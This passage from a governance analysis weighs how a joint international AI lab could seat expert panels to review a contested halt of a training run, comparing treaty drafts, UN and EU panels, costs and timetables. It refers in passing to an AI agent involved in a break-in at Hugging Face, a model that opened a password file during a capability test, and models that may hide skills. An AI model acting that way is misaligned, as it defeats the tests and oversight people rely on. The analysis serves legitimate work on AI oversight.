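Independent reviewers of frontier models are scarce, although there seems to be no published count of them. The people who know most about training such models usually learned it at a leading company, and most of those companies are American or Chinese. The outside groups that reviewed OpenAI's work in 2026 included METR, Redwood Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which are all American. If the United States were a party to the dispute, a strict nationality rule could exclude most of these groups' staff.

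METR's record shows how hard it is to avoid ties to laboratories. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk reviews, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. Of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three without company involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

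Free access is a much weaker tie than a salary, and METR could have learned far less without it. But a company can still withdraw that access after an unwelcome report. A joint lab could avoid this by giving reviewers a right to access and computing power that its managers can't cancel.

A reviewer's ties to a laboratory also don't show which way the reviewer will lean. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Despite his years in the industry, B would probably object to him more strongly than A would. A researcher at a rival laboratory might also favour a long halt, because it would give their employer time to catch up.

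### Filling a panel from a roster of 40

Exclusions can quickly use up a roster. Suppose the joint lab has approved 40 experts, including 12 nationals of state A and 12 of state B. Excluding both groups leaves 16. If half of those are excluded for ties to a laboratory, eight remain.

Suppose each of the eight is free this week with probability 60%, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least five is the sum of the chances that exactly five, six, seven or eight are free:

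0.279 + 0.209 + 0.090 + 0.017 = 0.59

The joint lab could therefore seat a panel of five 59% of the time and a panel of three 95% of the time, but one biased or mistaken member would have more influence on the smaller panel.

Excluding fewer people makes the panel easier to fill. The alternatives below use the same roster and 60% figure, and assume that A and B can each find an available nominee.

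| Rule | Five seats filled | Three seats filled | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude nationals and people with laboratory ties | 59% | 95% | Too few people left |
| Exclude nationals, disclose laboratory ties | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | Half the pool has ties |
| Disclose everything, draw at random from all 40 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | One side may get a majority by luck |
| One nominee each, other seats from the eight | 95% | 99.9% | With three seats, one neutral person may decide |

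Letting experts serve if they disclose their ties keeps the most knowledgeable people available. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) does this for experts on refrigerants. Disclosure works well for weak or old ties, but another state is unlikely to accept an employee of the government that called the halt just because she has declared her job.

A random draw prevents anyone from picking friends, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced panel. If five members are drawn from all 40 experts, nationals of one disputing state would hold at least three seats about 30% of the time. If three are drawn, they would hold at least two seats about 42% of the time. Drawing only from the eight neutral experts avoids this problem and still stops an official from choosing the three most agreeable.

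Nominees give each government someone it trusts on the panel, who can explain an unwelcome result at home. In traditional arbitration, the two nominees also choose the neutral member. Posner and Yoo warn that a nominee may agree to a biased third arbitrator through carelessness, or because the other side's nominee is cleverer. Drawing the neutral members by lot removes that risk. With five seats, three neutral experts could outvote both nominees, and the lab could fill every seat 95% of the time.

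These results depend on which members disagree. The roster is most likely to fail when they are the two with the most AI experts. If A and B each had only five nationals on the roster, 15 neutral experts would remain and the lab could fill a panel of five 99% of the time. Stricter rules on laboratory ties would make panels harder to fill. If free access like METR's counted as a tie and only four experts remained, a panel of five would be impossible, and the lab could fill a panel of three 48% of the time.

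The 60% is a guess, and the experts' availability wouldn't be fully independent, since a conference or an incident at another company could occupy several of them at once. If availability were 40%, the chance of seating five of the eight neutral experts would fall to 17%. If the joint lab paid all eight to be on call and this raised availability to 90%, the chance would rise to 99.5%. Without such payments, and with availability still at 60%, the lab would need 13 neutral experts for a 97% chance of seating five, which means a roster of about 65 people with the same mix of nationalities and ties.

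## How could a joint AI lab combine a standing body with experts chosen for the case?

Several groups have already drafted some of the rules a joint lab would need, in agreements that would let an international body pause a training run. Two standing panels of AI experts also began work in 2026, one at the United Nations (UN) and one in the European Union (EU).

### Treaty drafts with a power to pause

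The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. Its draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency and ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the agency's approval. The agency could demand checkpoints from these runs, and if it found worrying abilities or behaviour, it could pause a run until it judged the run safe.

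The joint lab's run would break the ban in less than three hours by passing 10^24 calculations, even if each of its 250,000 chips were only as fast as an Nvidia H100 and worked at 40% of its top speed. The lab would need a special exemption, which requires a two-thirds vote of the agency's 15-member Executive Council. The draft is still useful to A and B because it sets deadlines for many of the steps in a dispute.

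| Matter | Deadline in MIRI's draft | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a new run | 30 days, which the agency can extend without limit | Silence counts as approval |
| Emergency change to a training limit | Takes effect at once | Lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it |
| Council can't agree on such a change | 24 hours | A majority vote decides |
| Opening a suspected site to inspectors | 24 hours | The inspection begins |
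| Answering another member's complaint | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to clarify | The complaint can go to the council |
| Council's decision on the complaint | None | |
| Ending a pause | None | The agency decides when the run is safe |

The two empty deadlines matter most in a contested halt. A member can appeal if the agency takes too long to approve a new run, but the draft provides no appeal on whether a pause was justified. B could try the complaints procedure, but that is for complaints against another government, and here the agency would have ordered the pause. The agency's technical staff would also be judging their own decision. MIRI's rule for emergency changes to training limits would suit a halt better, because the change takes effect immediately but expires unless somebody else confirms it.

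MIRI's later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would start with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China. A small council can meet quickly, but if the two governments disagreed about a pause, no third member could break the tie.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose giving a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, the power to pause development. The institutes would test models during development, and if they found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure that development stopped. Some earlier proposals exempted an international laboratory from their limits, but Scholefield and colleagues reject that exemption, so their treaty would cover the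 joint lab.

Their list of provisions contains no deadline, no appeal, and no rule for inconclusive tests. Developers should convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises when the institutes determine that it does, and an inconclusive test leaves both questions unsettled. The list also has no rule for whose view prevails if A's institute finds the risk unacceptable and B's does not. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institute of the state that hosts the computers could end up with the best evidence.

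*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes something close to a joint lab, a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. It also proposes national rules under which authorities would halt runs that broke set standards, such as a duty to notify the government beforehand. Reviewers could settle a dispute about a missing notification in an afternoon, but they would need longer to rule on A's halt because it rests on what the model might be able to do.

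### The UN and EU panels

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two from any one country or organisation. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel analyses existing research in a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. It can also publish shorter briefs. Its mandate excludes military AI. The terms give the panel no right to see a checkpoint or a log, and they set no deadline for any particular case.

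The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, 62 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. A joint lab's panel should have the same protection. The brief drew its evidence from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, according to the panel's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. METR had published its final report only 26 days before the brief.

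At $20 million a day, 62 idle days would cost $1.24 billion. Nobody had asked the UN panel for a ruling, so the panel might work faster if someone did. But it would still depend on what the laboratory and other reviewers chose to release, and in the case of A and B there would be no METR report.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, also question why the panel picked this incident for its brief, and argue that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. A joint lab could avoid some of this criticism by having reviewers answer the questions in the challenge before adding any of their own. Tucker and colleagues also warn against reading an AI agent's written reasoning as if it revealed a human-like mind. Reviewers of A's test could therefore report that the model opened the password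 file, without claiming to know what it intended.

The EU's scientific panel is much closer to what A and B need because it is already a roster with permanent staff. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 to help enforce the EU's AI Act (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission can choose one member to lead each task and two to contribute, after considering their expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and any security concerns. A permanent secretariat manages these conflicts, and a reserve list supplies replacements.

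The panel's access to evidence is much weaker. To get information from a company, the lead member needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it if it foresees a risk to confidentiality. A formal warning to the AI Office requires a majority of all members. The regulation leaves deadlines to the panel's rules of procedure. Under these rules, a reviewer of the joint lab's test might spend longer getting 20 members' support than reading the log.

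The panel can meet at short notice. The European Commission lists a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, where its members met in person for the first time.

Neither panel could rule on contested halts as it stands. The UN panel would need a new mandate, and governments outside Europe would probably object to the EU panel, because at least four fifths of its members must come from the EU and its close partners. But individual members could join a joint lab's roster. They include Hjalmar Wijk, a Swede and one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. The lab would be competing for people who are already busy. Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU panel.

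The lab would also have to start building its roster early. The EU panel's members took their seats 451 days after the Commission adopted the rules. The UN panel took 170 days, counting to 12 February 2026, when its members' terms began, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. If the lab's members waited until the first training run to build a roster, the run could finish before the roster was ready.

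### Four designs for the password dispute

A joint lab could keep a full panel in permanent session, pick experts after each challenge, draw them from a roster run by permanent staff, or let embedded evaluators investigate and report to a separate panel. The table compares these four designs on the password dispute. The figures are estimates and allow three days for testing and one for writing under each design.

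| Design | Days to a first answer | Five-year cost, chips idle ($ million) | Five-year cost, chips reused ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full standing panel | 4 | 125 | 65 |
| Ad hoc panel | 12 | 240 | 60 |
| Roster with permanent staff | 5 | 120 | 45 |
| Embedded evaluators and a separate panel | 4 | 130 | 70 |

The costs cover the reviewers and the delay, assuming one contested halt in five years. Each day of delay costs $20 million if the chips sit idle, or $5 million if they do other work. The standing panel has nine full-time reviewers at $1 million a year each. The roster has 40 experts on call at $50,000 a year each, and four staff at $500,000. The fourth design costs as much as the roster plus six embedded evaluators, because somebody still has to form the panel the evaluators report to. The ad hoc panel costs nothing between disputes.

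The eight-day set-up figure comes from the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and agreed terms with its outside reviewers on 29 July. Eight days is within the 12 that A and B could allow, but an ad hoc panel probably couldn't be set up much faster, since OpenAI had agreed to the review and no government could veto a reviewer.

The other three designs cost almost the same if the chips sit idle. If a second halt occurred in the five years, the standing panel would become slightly cheaper than the roster. If the chips were reused, even the ad hoc panel would cost less than the standing one. Cost is therefore a poor basis for choosing among the three prepared designs, and independence matters more.

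The standing panel is weakest here because its members may have approved the faulty test in their routine work. Embedded evaluators may have done the same, and a separate panel that read only their report would repeat their mistakes. Roster members work elsewhere and would have had no part in the test, but they would know less about the lab's tools. In the procedure below, roster members therefore make the decision, and any embedded evaluators serve as guides and witnesses.

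### The first five days

This timetable is a proposal. Nobody has run the whole sequence, and each precedent supports only the step beside it.

| Hours after the challenge | Step | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B files its challenge, and the halt stays in place | Stockholm's arbitration staff watch a mailbox on evenings and weekends |
| 1 | Staff copy the logs, test files and recent checkpoints | Emergency arbitrators can order a party not to frustrate the proceedings |
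| 6 | Staff draw three neutral reviewers by lot; A and B name one each | The Olympic tribunal's list; the parties' nominees in the first hormones case |
| 12 | The roster's president rules on objections; access goes ahead unless nearly all uninvolved members object | The chemical weapons treaty's 12-hour vote |
| 24 | Reviewers load the checkpoint in a sealed environment | MIRI's 24-hour limit for opening a site |
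| 24–96 | Reviewers trace the six successes, repeat the test and try models on sale | The three-day auditing game |
| 96–108 | A and B comment on a draft | The WTO's rules for expert review groups |
| 120 | The panel issues a provisional ruling | Stockholm's five-day limit for a decision |
| Day 30 | A fuller review confirms or replaces it | The vaccine committee's second finding, on day 31 |

The joint lab would preserve the evidence before assembling the reviewers, because even a good panel cannot review a log that someone deleted soon after the halt. Perez proposes giving supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a stop. The duty officer on the panel's own staff would copy the evidence, rather than the engineers who built the test. Embedded evaluators, if the lab had any, could show the officer where to find it.

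B would choose its questions from a list the members had agreed on before the run, and A could add one question of its own. Choosing questions this way takes minutes, while negotiating new wording could take days.

The first 24 hours would stay on schedule only if the procedure had already been tested. Reviewers would need security clearances and contracts before the run began, and staff would need a copy of the lab's test environment that outsiders could use immediately. If the steps up to hour 24 took five times as long, the reviewers would still start on day 5, well within the 12-day limit.

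Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". The same applies to a power to review. Twice a year, the staff could stage a surprise challenge over an old checkpoint with a planted fault and record how long the reviewers took to gain access and find the fault. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want laboratories to publish how long they take to build a model and how long they take to check it. The drills would supply the checking time and teach the reviewers the lab's tools.

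A provisional ruling could be very short. Suppose the reviewers find that the model opened the password file in all six successes. They remove the file and run 300 attempts with each model. The checkpoint gets in 4 times, and the best model on sale gets in 5 times. The checkpoint's true success rate without the file is then unlikely to be above about 3%, and there is no sign that it is better than what criminals can already buy. The panel can report all this without calling the model safe. A may still think that one success in 75 is too many, but it would have to make that case to the other governments.

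The fuller review covers questions that take longer to answer, such as whether training rewarded the model for hunting for passwords. The staff would add specialists for these questions, as the vaccine committee did. They should also replace two of the three neutral reviewers, so that most of the neutral votes belong to people with no earlier ruling to defend. A roster of eight neutral experts would leave five to draw from. If each had a 60% chance of being free, the chance of finding at least two would be 91%.

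### Refusals, splits and repeated halts

Any state that hosts the computers can refuse access to them. If B is the host and refuses, the simplest answer is to leave the halt in place and let B's challenge lapse after 48 hours. A refusal by A would be harder to handle, because ending the halt would mean restarting a run that nobody had checked. To limit the harm from delay, MIRI's draft lets officials watch a suspected site during the 24 hours and inspect people and vehicles that leave. It also requires both the inspected state and the accuser to approve the inspectors, so a state could still stall by rejecting names unless the agency had settled its lists beforehand.

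A joint lab has a better option because it knows where its evidence is. It could keep an encrypted second copy of each checkpoint, with the logs, in another member state, and the panel could work there if the host refused to cooperate. The second copy would give thieves another target. Neither the copy nor any panel could stop a determined host from restarting the run on its own territory, though the other members could withdraw their staff and money.

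To help reviewers notice if lab staff withhold logs, the lab's systems could send the panel's staff a fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A missing or edited log would then show up in the first hour. Fingerprints can't reveal events the system never recorded, so reviewers should rely on the logs as little as they can. They need the logs to learn whether the model used the password, but they can run the test themselves to find out how often it succeeds without the password. Any single reviewer should be able to demand a file, because the EU panel's one-third rule would let a few hesitant colleagues protect whoever was hiding it.

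A split vote is less of a problem than it looks. With five reviewers, any majority includes at least one neutral member, so neither government can win with its own nominee alone. Suppose each reviewer judges a question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is then right 94% of the time. If the two nominees always back their own governments, their votes cancel out and the three neutral reviewers decide, with a majority that is right 90% of the time. Letting A and B each name a reviewer therefore lowers accuracy slightly. Reviewers who rely on the same flawed test would do worse than either figure. The ruling should give the vote on each question and the evidence that would change the minority's mind, to guide the fuller review.

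A might lose and halt the run again the next morning over a different test. MIRI's draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. Twenty halts of five days each would idle the joint lab for 100 days and cost $2 billion, so an annual limit on halts would have to be much lower. But a low limit could also block justified halts, because the lab might have five real alarms in a bad year.

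Punishing failed halts could also discourage warnings. If A lost its power after two mistakes, it might keep a third warning to itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. They also suggest judging a decision by what the person knew at the time, not by how it turned out. The lab could use that test for repeated halts. A member would need fresh evidence for each one, and would lose the right to act alone only if the panel found that it had ignored facts it already had. After that, it could still halt a run with one other member's support.

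The result on day 5 may also be inconclusive, for example if the model behaves differently in the repaired network and the reviewers can't tell why. Under MIRI's draft, the pause would continue. The proposal here is to keep the halt in place until the fuller review on day 30. If that is inconclusive too, the run resumes without internet access and with the repaired test at every new checkpoint, unless a majority of members votes to keep it stopped. Members who fear an enormous loss will find this default too lenient and may want to reverse it. Either way, the members should choose a default before the run starts.

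### Binding findings or a duty to explain

If the panel's findings were binding, a ruling for B would end the halt on day 5, but A might contest every name on the roster and still refuse to comply.

Under an advisory system that shifts the burden of justification, the panel's finding takes effect by default, and a member who wants to resist it must give reasons and find support. If the panel reports that the password explains the successes, the halt ends 48 hours later unless A gives written reasons and persuades one other member to back it. That extends the halt by at most 14 days. If the panel instead confirms the danger, restarting requires the agreement of four of the five members. The thresholds differ because a needless 14-day wait costs at most $280 million, while a mistaken restart may be impossible to undo.

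Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose that the public record name anyone who overrides a warning. A minister who had to sign a statement explaining why A rejected the panel's finding would probably read the finding before deciding.

The default effect of a panel's finding matters more than its label. Austria's ban on growing modified maize outlasted four unfavourable reviews under a rule that required EU ministers to vote before the ban could end. If a finding instead takes effect unless enough members object, the government that disagrees with the evidence has to build a coalition. A's allies may still back it out of loyalty, whatever the engineers find, so the extension needs a limit after which no vote can renew it.

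### Would governments accept this?

Many people would expect governments to reject a panel's rulings, because a government answers to its citizens if a model trained with its money attacks their hospitals, and a panel of engineers does not. The United States has already objected to a much weaker body, a UN panel that can't order anyone to do anything. According to Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, a US representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". The representative also complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, although the Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that they came from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review.

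Even the proposals that include a power to pause leave governments in charge. Scholefield and colleagues would give member states final responsibility for enforcing a pause. MIRI's draft would let governments sabotage or seize AI computers as a last resort, so MIRI evidently didn't expect everyone to obey the agency.

But the joint lab's panel would rule only on facts, and the members would still decide how much risk to accept. Some governments also want more international oversight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries have signed it and the EU has backed it. The US resisted, partly because of the influence authoritarian governments might have, but five states that had chosen each other as partners would have less reason to worry about that.

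The members would also have given up some control before any panel met, because they agreed to let one state halt the run for all of them. The panel gives B a way to question A's safety decision. Without a panel, whoever could put the most pressure on the others, or the state with the computers, would decide the dispute.

This reply is weaker if the facts and the judgement are hard to separate. A finding that a model "may be hiding a skill" depends so much on the reviewers' judgement that a government could fairly say the reviewers had decided the case. The members could make such findings purely advisory, with no default effect, and let only the numerical results of agreed tests end a halt. A government that rejected even this would be asking its partners to stop a run on its word alone, and they would be wise to settle whether they accept that before giving it the power to halt.
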